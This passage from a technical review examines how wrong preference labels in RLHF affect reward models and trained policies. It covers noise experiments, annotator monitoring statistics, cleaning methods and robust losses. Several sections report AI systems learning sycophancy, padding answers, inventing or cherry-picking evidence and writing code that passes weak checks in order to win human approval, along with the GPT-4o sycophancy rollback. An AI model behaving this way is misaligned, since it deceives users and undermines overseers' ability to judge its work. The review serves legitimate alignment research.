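On HH_Golden, flipping 10% of the preference labels turned a policy that usually beat its starting point into one that usually lost to it. Ranking accuracy, the share of test pairs that the policy's implied scores put in the right order, fell by only 5 points, so a developer who monitored accuracy alone would have underestimated the damage. Xu and colleagues attribute the fragility to the dataset, whose chosen and rejected answers come from clearly different sources.

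The results on UltraFeedback show the opposite mismatch. With 40% of labels flipped, the policy could barely rank answers, yet its win rate was almost as high as with clean labels. Part of that win rate must come from something other than correct preferences. The policy may have learned from both chosen and rejected answers to write in a style that DeepSeek-V3 rates highly.

Larger models also did worse as label errors increased. With 20% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, Llama-3.1-8B won 62.9% of comparisons and Mistral-7B won 45.8%, with GPT-4o as the judge. With 40% flipped, they won 56.1% and 35.4%. Xu and colleagues give no clean-label result for these two models, so the size of the loss is uncertain, but Mistral-7B ended up worse than before preference training.

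### Why some losses are large and others small

| Study | Wrong labels | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afsharrad and colleagues | 25% replaced at random | Reward model's RewardBench score | 0.843 to 0.804 |
| Gao, Alon and Metzler | 10 points more, below 30% | Policy's win rate | Loss under 10 points |
| Gao, Alon and Metzler | 10 points more, above 40% | Policy's win rate | Loss of 20–30 points |
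| Xu and colleagues, UltraFeedback | 10%, by content | Policy's win rate | 67.0% to 60.1% |
| Xu and colleagues, HH_Golden | 10%, by content | Policy's win rate | 87.0% to 34.1% |

Much of the spread comes from the starting flip rate, since a 10-point increase does far more harm near 50% than near zero. Random flips at a rate below 50% also leave the order of any two answers intact. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that a reward with the right order is enough to improve a policy over the starting model, though not to guarantee that it does as well as with clean labels. Errors that depend on the content of the answers can reverse the order, in which case the proof no longer applies.

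The apparent effect of label errors also depends on how it is measured. A benchmark such as RewardBench tests whether the reward model can pick the better of two existing answers. A trained policy writes new answers, which may be the kind that the reward model overrates. A small drop in RewardBench score is therefore weak evidence that the policy will be fine.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained models on math problems with varying shares of wrong answer keys. The paper found no safe level of error, and noise rates of 20–30% already caused measurable losses. With 10% of the keys wrong, the models' reasoning became 76 tokens shorter on AIME, a hard competition test. Yet with every key wrong, accuracy on AIME was only 11.4 points below that of a model trained on clean data, so much of a model's mathematical ability survives bad training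 signals. Answer keys differ from preference labels, however, in that a wrong key favors no particular style.

In all these experiments, researchers introduced the errors themselves. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) instead looked at errors already in the data, sorting HH-RLHF pairs into robust, ambiguous and non-robust preferences. Policies did better when their reward model was trained only on the robust pairs. The paper takes this as a sign of noisy labels in the full dataset. But robust pairs may also be clearer and easier to learn from, so the gain does not measure how much harm the wrong labels did.

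### Flattery

Systematic errors can change a policy's behavior in a predictable direction. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works this out for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk summarize the result, the direction of change depends on how agreement with the user and the learned score vary together among the starting model's answers. In the simplest case, agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers score higher on average. For a small change,

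increase in agreement ≈ q × (1 − q) × score gap / β

where q is the share of answers that agree at the start.

A bias too small to notice in the labels can become the policy's usual behavior. Suppose 30% of a model's answers go along with a user's mistake, and annotators choose the agreeing answer 52.5% of the time when all else is equal, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.1. With β at 0.1, the formula gives an increase of 21 points, to 51%, while the exact optimum is 54%. If the developer halves β, agreement rises to 76% on the same labels.

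That is a calculation, and the direct evidence is weaker. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in several commercial assistants and a preference for it in human labels. Other researchers found that some forms of sycophancy increase after RLHF, and OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025 because it flattered users. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* calls the earlier evidence mostly observational, because it often does not show whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or a combination of the two is responsible. Pan and colleagues state that policy training amplifies errors from noisy labels, but their supporting statistics describe datasets rather than policies.

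### Needless length

The link between labels and length is easier to observe. Duan and colleagues scored answers from the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer is deliberately longer and better formatted. A standard reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.488 with length, so it tended to give longer answers higher scores even though the test made the worse answers longer.

Policies trained on such scores become wordy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton mention that in other experiments their optimized policies wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues used a reward model trained on votes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and the resulting policy wrote longer answers of lower quality. No one collected the labels again without a length bias in either case, so part of the effect may come from the reward model's own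 shortcuts. Wu's result that random label flips strengthen the correlation with length also suggests this.

### Answers that persuade without being right

Training on human approval may teach a policy to mislead people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on questions about long stories and on programming problems, both of which have known answers. For the story questions, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of arguments about such questions and the other on general chatbot comparisons. For programming, they had too few human evaluations to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, to imitate their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

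People then judged answers from before and after training. They had three minutes for a story question and ten for a program.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

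Correctness hardly changed. The trained models invented evidence or cherry-picked it from the stories, and they wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the checks people were likely to run.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code behind the story results and reported serious problems in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* Neither reward model saw the story, and the policy saw only its opening, which in about 86–88% of cases was too little to determine the right answer. The trained policy had learned to answer "A" almost every time, or "B" almost every time, and to give an argument for that answer.

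Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason step by step. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new model but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to learn, but not all of the original result.

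Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human evaluation. They also found that the programming setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but did not test how much that mattered. The first author of the original study told them that the human judges in an earlier experiment had not seen the whole story either. They reply that those judges had other sources of information.

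Wen and colleagues' experiment is still informative about the narrower case where neither the policy nor the judge can identify the right answer, so the judge can reward only persuasive argument. An annotator who labels an advanced mathematics answer without knowing the subject is in much the same position. But the experiment does not show that ordinary RLHF, with capable models and adequate information, makes models misleading. Chandna and colleagues accept that the incentive exists and has had effects in commercial systems, though they trace those effects to training on user feedback rather than on annotators' labels.

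### How an error outlives its round

Developers often repeat the process, collecting labels on the new policy's answers and training again. In principle this corrects errors, because annotators see the overrated answers and can mark them down. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds, with new labels on 1,000 prompts in each. Gold scores improved and overoptimization shrank, though most of the gain came in the first three rounds and some overoptimization remained.

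The best approach was to restart the policy from the original model each time and train the reward model on the labels from all rounds. Continuing from the latest policy was risky because a better reward model does not always undo what the policy learned from a bad one. In one such setup, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Blending the latest policy with its own starting point worked better on average but did not fix the worst runs.

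The gold model gave error-free labels in every round, so these results are about mistakes in the reward model. Annotator errors could persist in ways the experiment could not detect.

If label errors teach a policy to flatter, later rounds may not correct the habit, partly because the policy generates the answers that annotators compare. Annotators can penalize flattery only when one answer in a pair flatters and the other does not, and such pairs become rarer as the habit grows stronger. They make up 50% of randomly drawn pairs when half of the policy's answers flatter, 9.5% when 95% do, and about 2% when 99% do.

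Reusing old labels adds to the problem. Wolf and colleagues found that keeping every label was best, but their old labels were correct. Suppose the first round of labels biases scores by 0.5 points, and annotators in later rounds are neutral. If each round has the same number of labels, a reward model trained on all of them still has a bias of about 0.25 points after the second round and 0.12 after the fourth. Dropping the old labels would remove this bias but also lose the useful information in them. If later annotators still share the bias, the new labels will contain it too.

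AI judges could perpetuate an error even after the annotators have changed. A language model trained on biased human labels may learn the bias, and developers may then use that model to label new answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three language models chose flattering answers much more often than people did. This is consistent with learning the bias from preference labels, but the models could have picked it up from other training data. To settle the question, researchers would have to train otherwise identical judges on biased and unbiased human labels, then train a policy on each judge's labels and compare the results.

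## Whether errors can be caught while data is being collected

Labeling mistakes are easiest to fix before developers train a reward model on the labels. Vendors usually deliver preference data in batches over several weeks, so developers have several chances to catch mistakes.

### A collection run, week by week

Lambert describes a typical contract as lasting about six weeks. Before it begins, the developer and the vendor agree on detailed written instructions that set priorities and cover awkward cases. The vendor then delivers a batch of labels each week. The two sides spend much of the first weeks working out what the labels should capture and how to collect them. Developers expect to discard more of these early batches because of quality problems. They hope the data will be visibly improving the model by week four or five.

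The developer needs working training code and tests before the first batch arrives. Without them, the developer can take weeks to tell the vendor what to correct. Pausing collection is also difficult because vendors schedule annotators weeks or months ahead. If annotators misread an instruction, the mistake affects a sixth of the order if the developer discovers it after the first batch, and five sixths if the developer discovers it after week five.

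The labels may be good even if the model hasn't improved by week five. Lambert notes that a team new to RLHF may not be able to turn the data into better test results, and may then have to keep collecting labels on answers from a model it doesn't trust. Developers therefore also watch for signs that appear sooner and reflect label quality more directly.

### What each warning sign catches

| Warning sign | What it catches | How soon | What it misses |
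|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual speed or answer patterns | Automated clicking, always choosing one side | Same day | Guesses that look varied |
| Failed gold questions | Guessing, misread rules | Within a day for guessing, about two weeks for mild carelessness | Errors on close pairs |
| Falling agreement | More random error, unclear instructions | One batch for a large fall | Errors that annotators share |
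| Reward models that contradict the labels | A change from earlier batches | When the second or a later batch arrives | Errors already present in earlier batches |
| Trial training run | Broken data, labels that don't help | Days for broken data, often weeks for a clear gain | Which annotator is responsible |

Software can check answer patterns while people are still working. If the developer randomizes which answer appears on the left, a careful annotator should choose each side about half the time. Choosing the left answer in 60% of 200 pairs is 2.8 standard errors from an even split, where a standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in a measured figure. At 1,000 labels a week, a run of 15 choices of the same side should occur by chance only about once in 33 weeks. Speed is less informative, as the earlier studies of annotators found, but checking it catches people who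 judge two long answers in three seconds.

Gold questions catch guessing almost as quickly. If a careful annotator gets 95% of them right, a test of ten questions with a pass mark of eight fails a careful annotator about 1% of the time and a guesser about 95% of the time. Mild carelessness takes much longer to find. An annotator who guesses on a fifth of pairs still gets 86% of gold questions right, and the developer needs about 110 questions to tell this annotator from a careful one with a 5% risk of error either way. If one pair in 20 is a gold question, an annotator who labels 1,000 pairs a week will take about two weeks to answer that many. A total of 110 gold questions is close to the upper end of the range that Liu and colleagues recommend.

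### How large a fall in agreement shows up

To track agreement, the developer has two people label some of the pairs in each batch. If agreement was previously a, and falls in a batch with n double-labeled pairs, the size of the fall in standard errors is

z = fall / √(a × (1 − a) / n)

With 200 pairs, a fall from 73% to 65% is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A fall of 2 points is about 0.6 standard errors. The developer would need about 1,900 pairs for a 2-point fall to reach 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for a 5% risk of a false alarm. Collecting that many pairs at 200 a week would take more than nine weeks, which is longer than the contract.

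Even 1,900 pairs would catch a real 2-point fall only about half the time, because chance can make the measured fall smaller than the real one. The third column of the table gives the number of pairs needed to catch the fall 80% of the time. The last column uses the earlier calculation for random flips, in which the information in a label on a close pair is proportional to 2 × agreement − 1.

| Agreement falls from 73% to | Pairs for 1.96 standard errors | Pairs to catch it 80% of the time | Loss of information per label |
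|---|---|---|---|
| 71% | 1,900 | 3,900 | 9% |
| 69% | 470 | 990 | 17% |
| 65% | 120 | 250 | 35% |
| 61% | 53 | 110 | 52% |

If the errors are random, the falls that a weekly check misses are also the least harmful. A developer who overlooks a 2-point fall needs about 10% more labels to make up for it, so checking thousands of extra pairs to find it would rarely be worthwhile.

These numbers are correct only if the starting figure of 73% is exact. If it also comes from only 200 pairs, the fall to 65% is 1.7 standard errors instead of 2.5. The developer can make the baseline more precise by combining several calibration batches, but only if the instructions were the same for all of them.

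An average for the whole team can also hide one careless annotator. Suppose one person in a team of 20 starts choosing at random. Their agreement with colleagues falls from 73% to 50%, but only a tenth of the double-labeled pairs involve them, so the team's average falls by just 2.3 points. Breaking the same 200 pairs down by annotator gives about 20 pairs each. The random annotator should match a colleague on about 10 of them, and a careful one on 14 or 15. With so few pairs, there is more than a one-in-three chance that at least one careful annotator will match on 10 or fewer. A low score is therefore a good reason to give someone more gold questions, but not enough to justify dismissing them.

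### Checks that use the whole batch

The developer can use reward models trained on earlier batches to check every label in a new batch, not only those on double-labeled pairs. If several models score the rejected answer much higher than the chosen one, the label is worth rechecking. If the models disagree, the two answers are probably close in quality or unlike the earlier data, and a second human opinion may help.

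The overall share of labels that the models contradict is sensitive to changes in the flip rate. Suppose the models are right on 75% of pairs and the flip rate rises from 16% to 23%, roughly what a fall in agreement from 73% to 65% implies. The share of contradicted labels would then rise from 33% to 36.5%, a difference of about five standard errors on a batch of 5,000. But harder prompts would also raise the share.

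A trial training run tests the entire process and quickly exposes technical faults, such as a file that swaps the chosen and rejected answers, because the reward model then learns to prefer the worse ones. Carelessness is harder to detect, because a test on 1,000 pairs has a margin of error of about 3 points, well above the 0.9-point drop that Wu measured with 10% of labels reversed. The result also cannot identify a careless annotator because, as *How Humans Help LLMs* points out, developers pool each person's labels with other people's and often with AI-generated data.

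More checks also mean more false alarms. Checking five signs every week for six weeks makes 30 tests. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 79%. Requiring a change of three standard errors lowers that chance to about 8%, but it then takes about 280 double-labeled pairs, instead of 120, for a fall from 73% to 65% to reach the threshold. A developer could use the looser threshold to decide what to inspect and the stricter one to decide when to stop collection.

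### Annotators who change over time

Annotators may learn the rules, grow tired or discover shortcuts, so their labels can drift during a run. The answers they compare also change, since developers often switch to a newer model between batches. If the newer model's answers are closer in quality, annotators can agree less often even if they are working just as carefully. A developer can separate the two causes by mixing some pairs from the first week into later batches. If agreement on the old pairs holds steady, the new answers are the more likely cause of any overall drop. Giving the old pairs to annotators who have not seen them prevents memory from affecting the result.

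Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that distressing work changes annotators' preferences. They suggest looking for sudden shifts in the labels around known events, such as a revised rulebook, a new model version or a change in the vendor's policies. Timestamps are often available and can show how long someone has worked without a break. Annotator identifiers are less reliably available, but they let a developer see whether one person's choices shift during a session and whether many people's choices shift together. The share of sensitive prompts in someone's recent work is a rough measure of their exposure to distressing material.

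If the drift disappears after the developer accounts for prompt topics, model version and rule changes, that would count against the untested hypothesis. The cause would still be unknown if the drift remained.

Simple counts can also show that annotators' preferences are drifting. If annotators chose the longer answer 55% of the time in early batches, a rise to 60% reaches 1.96 standard errors with about 380 labels. Every label counts towards this total, so one batch is usually enough. However, the developer has to think of measuring length, and must still check whether the longer answers have become better.

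### Errors that everyone shares

Agreement between annotators can rise while their labels become less accurate. Suppose annotators are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, so that any two of them agree on 68% of pairs. A badly worded update to the instructions then leads all of them to choose the worse answer on 30% of pairs because it is padded. Agreement on those pairs rises to 100%, which raises overall agreement to 78%, while overall accuracy falls to 56%.

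The other checks that rely on these annotators don't reveal the habit either, because it raises both the annotators' self-consistency and a reward model's measured accuracy on their labels. Gold questions help only if some of them include a padded answer and someone without the habit chose the correct answer. A sudden rise in agreement might make a developer suspicious, but agreement won't suddenly rise if the annotators had the habit from the first week.

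Research on scalable oversight, which studies how to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot fully check, treats shared human error as a central problem. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. The paper is mainly about AI systems that carry out safety research, but part of its argument applies to preference labels. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the same reviewers may find fewer faults after each round even if the remaining faults are just as serious.

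*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, where Bowkis and colleagues work, proposes a way to tolerate such errors without knowing where they are. It starts from debate, in which one AI system defends a statement, another attacks it, and people answer questions that help settle the dispute. The proposal assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions. The attacking system may overrule that share of the answers, so in theory the defender wins only if its argument would survive any set of errors of that size.

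It is hard to decide which questions to count when measuring how often people are wrong. They might be wrong on only 2% of ordinary questions, but the debating systems could learn to ask mostly about that 2%. Preference training has the same weakness, so checks on annotators should include answers from the latest policy, even if those answers are rare or strange.

A commenter on the post asked how to measure ε when many questions have no known answer. One suggestion was to give some questions to larger or more expert teams with more time and compare the answers. The other was to raise the assumed ε until the method stops being useful, then lower it slightly. The second approach sets ε by how much error the method can tolerate, so it provides no evidence about how often people are wrong.

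### Evidence from outside the annotation team

A small number of expert labels can reveal an error that all the annotators make, as long as the experts don't make it too. In the example of padded answers, suppose experts are right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent of the annotators'. They agree with the annotators on 74% of pairs before the shared error appears and 55% after, a drop of about three standard errors with only 50 pairs. Judging a single annotator this way can take hundreds or thousands of pairs, but here the developer can pool everyone's labels because all the annotators make the same error.

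Rarer errors take more expert labels to detect. If the habit affects 3% of pairs instead of 30%, it takes about 2,000 expert labels for the change in the match rate to reach 1.96 standard errors. Experts can save effort by focusing on pairs where a suspected bias would matter, such as those where the longer answer won.

If the annotators had the habit from the first batch, the developer has no earlier match rate for comparison and might attribute the low rate to differences in taste. The developer can then learn more from the direction of the disagreements. In this example, if ordinary disagreements split evenly by length, the annotators favor the longer answer in about 80% of their disagreements with the experts. Differences in taste could also produce a one-sided pattern, so someone still has to read the pairs.

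Tasks with known answers don't depend on anyone's taste. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 British freelancers 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Participants first estimated which answer was right, then saw an answer from GPT-4, an older model that was right on 75% of the questions. They knew the model was usually but not always right. After about 20 minutes of online research on each question, they gave a final estimate.

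Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though more so when it was right. Their final answers were correct about 73–74% of the time, slightly less often than if they had always accepted GPT-4's answer. Many took their failure to find contradicting evidence as confirmation. One participant who chose a wrong answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

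Half the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer, but these brought no overall improvement. When the answer was wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

In an ordinary labeling project, this error would look like reliable work, because annotators who all accepted the AI's answers would agree 100% of the time but be right 75% of the time. Preference annotators don't usually see an AI recommendation, so the finding applies most closely to projects that show suggested labels, or to annotators who assume that a confident answer must be right. The participants were also not experts, and experts might have accepted fewer wrong answers.

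Planted flaws test whether annotators notice a particular kind of mistake. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban. Experts verified correct solutions and marked or described the errors in many of the flawed ones. The researchers used the collection to test whether AI judges could tell if a solution was flawed and identify what was wrong with it. Identifying the error matters because a judge can reject a flawed answer for a bad reason. One part of the programming data contains arguments that correctly classify a program as right or wrong but misidentify what is wrong with it.

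A developer could use such material as gold questions for human annotators and require a written reason for each choice. With forty planted flaws, the developer can estimate the share that annotators catch to within about 15 percentage points, which is enough to expose a type of mistake that most of them miss. But planted flaws only cover the mistakes someone thought to plant. Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI systems may make errors that don't resemble human ones. They suggest an exercise in which one team has an AI system hide errors in research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help, which would show the types of error that escape review.

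They also suggest using research problems whose solutions appeared after a model's training data ended. People can judge the model's work without knowing the solution, and researchers can compare those judgments with the known result. For most preference data, the nearest equivalent is an outcome that users experience later, such as whether advice helped or code kept working. This evidence is independent of the annotators' first impressions, but it usually arrives after the collection run has ended.

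### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI learned about one bias in its training signal only after release. It finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of why its tests did not prevent the release.

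OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. This update added one based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. These clicks are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can also favor agreeable answers. The update also included changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It did not report how much each change contributed.

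The tests before release generally looked good, including scores on fixed sets of prompts and a trial in which a small number of users seemed to like the new model. None of the tests required for release specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the model despite these concerns because users in the trial had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call".

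A larger user trial might only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. The trial measured approval partly through the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that had supplied the new reward signal, so a shared taste for agreeable answers would have raised both the reward and the trial results. The expert testers' evidence was more independent, because they had long experience of designing models and judged the answers against OpenAI's written principles, but their concerns were hard to quantify.

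OpenAI monitored the model for two days after the rollout, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. That night the company changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

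OpenAI also added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said that behavior problems could now block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trials looked good. It planned an optional early testing phase for users who wanted to give direct feedback.

For GPT-5, released that August, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the sycophancy score on a fixed set of test conversations fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main fast model. If the test used the same grader as training, part of that improvement could come from the model learning what the grader penalizes. In early trials, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less among paying users.

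## Repairing a finished dataset and training on imperfect labels

After a collection run ends, the developer usually has to work with the labels already collected. They can remove or flip labels that look wrong, or keep every label and change the training loss so that wrong labels affect the model less.

### Finding suspect labels

The simplest way to check a label is to have a model score both answers and treat the label as suspect if the rejected answer scores higher. The scorer can be a language model or a reward model. Some developers train several reward models on the dataset itself and look at the average score gap between the chosen and rejected answers. Others use public reward models and take a majority vote.

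A negative gap suggests a wrong label, while a gap near zero suggests a close pair, on which a single label is little better than chance. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* that when annotators are evenly split on a pair, measuring the split to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 97 labels. They propose dropping pairs with a small gap, whether positive or negative.

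To test the idea, they had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs from HH-RLHF 12 times each. In the 20% of pairs with the smallest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times on less than 40% of pairs and matched the dataset's label less than half the time. In the 20% with the largest gaps, it gave the same verdict every time on more than 50% and matched the label 83% of the time. Dropping close pairs has a drawback, however, since Wu's experiments suggest that reward models learn much of what they know from them.

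Reward models contradict a large share of the labels in public datasets. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored five datasets with an independent reward model. In four of them, the chosen answer scored higher than the rejected one in only 70–80% of pairs. Many of the contradicted labels are probably correct, because the reward model makes mistakes too.

This makes flipping labels riskier than removing them. If 60% of the flagged labels are wrong, removing them all loses the 40% that are right, while flipping them all corrects the 60% but makes the other 40% wrong. At a 40% error rate, a label on a close pair carries only about 4% as much information as a clean one.

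### Thirteen cleaning methods compared

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares 13 cleaning methods in a benchmark, PrefCleanBench. The benchmark uses four datasets (HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2), with training sets of 8,677 to 160,800 pairs. After cleaning each dataset, Yeh and Li fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the chosen answers and then trained it with DPO.

Eight of the methods look for wrong labels:

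- GPT-4o scores both answers from 1 to 10.
- Eight reward models trained on the dataset supply an average score gap, and the method flags the 10–40% of pairs with the lowest gaps.
- Six public reward models score each pair, and the method flags it if all six, or more than half, favor the rejected answer.

Each of these four checks has one version that removes the flagged pairs and one that flips their labels.

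The other five methods use rules of thumb about data quality. Two tag prompts by topic and keep 6,000, either those with the most tags or a set with varied tags. The remaining three use instruction-following difficulty, which is how unpredictable an answer is with the prompt divided by how unpredictable it is without it. One of these filters on the chosen answer's ratio, and the other two remove or flip pairs based on the difference between the two answers' ratios.

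Yeh and Li scored each trained policy's answers with a separate reward model and used GPT-4o to compare them with answers from a policy trained on the uncleaned data. The table gives the average reward, followed by the share of 200 comparisons that the policy trained on cleaned data won or tied.

| Method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
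| GPT-4o, remove | 6.113 / 49.0% | 4.189 / 67.5% | 6.928 / 73.0% | 5.657 / 47.0% |
| GPT-4o, flip | 5.766 / 57.0% | 3.991 / 58.5% | 5.745 / 62.5% | 5.300 / 51.5% |
| Score gap, remove | 6.333 / 68.0% | 3.889 / 68.0% | 6.482 / 66.5% | 6.534 / 63.5% |
| Score gap, flip | 5.248 / 52.0% | 4.114 / 69.0% | 6.125 / 64.5% | 5.207 / 46.5% |
| All six models, remove | 6.278 / 61.5% | 4.050 / 63.0% | 3.273 / 52.5% | 5.211 / 52.0% |
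| All six models, flip | 6.842 / 62.5% | 4.020 / 63.0% | 3.201 / 55.5% | 5.371 / 42.0% |
| Majority of six, remove | 7.287 / 70.5% | 4.253 / 65.0% | 8.478 / 77.0% | 6.834 / 75.0% |
| Majority of six, flip | 7.010 / 69.5% | 4.028 / 63.5% | 3.179 / 55.0% | 5.458 / 49.5% |
| Most tags | 6.720 / 76.0% | 4.001 / 63.5% | 7.034 / 78.0% | 6.518 / 55.0% |
| Varied tags | 6.770 / 69.5% | 3.905 / 63.5% | 7.174 / 71.0% | 6.682 / 62.5% |
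| Difficulty, remove | 3.972 / 38.5% | 3.843 / 58.0% | 6.244 / 67.5% | 5.826 / 53.0% |
| Difficulty difference, remove | 5.817 / 73.0% | 3.992 / 69.0% | 7.105 / 77.0% | 6.750 / 65.0% |
| Difficulty difference, flip | 5.327 / 56.5% | 4.065 / 65.0% | 5.228 / 66.0% | 5.496 / 47.5% |

Removing pairs that a majority of the six reward models rejected gave the highest average reward on all four datasets, and it was the only method that beat uncleaned data on all four. Cleaning lowered the average reward in 30 of the 52 results. Removing pairs beat flipping their labels in 16 of 20 direct comparisons.

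The win-or-tie rates look better than they are. If ties count in full, two equally good policies that tie 30% of the time would each score 65%. With 200 comparisons, the margin of error is about 6 or 7 percentage points.

Yeh and Li read 100 HelpSteer2 pairs, 50 that the majority had rejected and 50 that it had kept. Many of the rejected pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Flipping the label cannot fix a poor prompt, and some of the rejected labels were already correct.

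Some of the benefit may therefore be unrelated to wrong labels. The method that keeps the prompts with the most tags doesn't use the labels at all. On HH-RLHF it discarded roughly 96% of the data, yet the average reward rose from 6.001 to 6.720. Better prompts or less training could explain the increase. None of the 13 methods removes pairs at random, a control that would help separate these explanations.

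The PKU-SafeRLHF results are also strange. Removing only the pairs that all six models rejected cut the average reward to 3.273, but the majority rule, which removes those pairs and others, raised it to 8.478. Yeh and Li give no error bars, so chance variation in training may account for some of the differences.

Voting may work better than a single judge simply because the six models are more accurate together. The paper suggests that voting helps because pairs with two bad answers get mixed votes and are more likely to be removed, but the arithmetic does not support this. If each model guessed independently, at least four of six would reject the label only 34% of the time, while a single guessing judge would reject it 50% of the time.

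The best share of data to remove is also uncertain. Yeh and Li put it at 20–30%, based on two methods tested at four rates on each dataset. But the average reward peaked in that range in only three of the eight series. In the main results, they also chose the best rate for each dataset after seeing how each rate performed, which inflates those methods' scores.

The majority rule raised the average reward in 26 of 28 further tests with other training algorithms and in 11 of 16 with four other base models. All five failures with the other base models were on UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2.

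### Models that check other models' cleaning

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models similar to the ones that did the cleaning. GPT-4o both flags labels and judges the trained policies, using the same prompt. Six reward models select which pairs to remove, and a seventh scores the outcome. If all these models give higher scores to long, tidy answers, removing labels that conflict with that bias will raise the scores even if the removed labels were right.

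Yeh and Li repeated the scoring with two more reward models. By the scores of the first, which belongs to the same series as one of the six voters, majority removal came first on only two of the four datasets, and uncleaned data did slightly better on UltraFeedback. By the scores of the second, OffsetBias, which was trained on data meant to reduce the biases of automatic judges, majority removal came first on all four. This makes it less likely that a shared bias is the whole explanation. Using the same model to clean the data and judge the results doesn't guarantee a good result either. After GPT-4o removed labels from HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2, the new policies had win-or-tie rates below 50% with GPT-4o as the judge.

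In a check on 50 HH-RLHF prompts, human judgments of the trained policies agreed well with GPT-4o's. This supports using GPT-4o as a judge on this dataset, but it doesn't show that the removed labels were wrong. Yeh and Li acknowledge that they cannot measure how many wrong labels each method catches or how many good ones it discards, because nobody knows the correct labels.

Tasks with checkable answers provide more independent evidence. Djuhera and colleagues selected pairs from their five datasets to build a new one, UltraMix. It is 30% smaller than TuluDPO, the best of the five, but produced better scores on key benchmarks in a test suite that includes mathematics and programming. They selected pairs by prompt quality and task type as well as by reward scores, and found that filtering on a single signal was not enough. The improvement therefore cannot be credited to removing wrong labels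 alone.

### Losses that allow for wrong labels

A developer can instead keep the whole dataset and change the loss. Write Δ for the score of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. The ordinary loss is −log σ(Δ). *Label smoothing* treats each label as partly a vote for the other answer:

loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) − ε log σ(−Δ)

The developer chooses ε, often by estimating the flip rate. Smoothing stops the reward model from becoming too confident about any one label, but it doesn't undo the effect of flips. If 90% of people prefer answer A and annotators flip 20% of labels, the ordinary loss already shrinks the score gap from 2.20 to 1.05. With ε at 20%, smoothing shrinks it further, to 0.59.

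If the developer knows the flip rate, another loss can recover the true gap:

loss = [−(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) + ε log σ(−Δ)] / (1 − 2ε)

If ε is 20% and the correct answer scores 1 point higher, this loss is −0.02 for a correct label and 1.65 for a flipped one. The average over 80% correct and 20% flipped labels is 0.31, exactly the ordinary loss on a correct label. Averaged over many labels, training therefore proceeds as if every label were correct.

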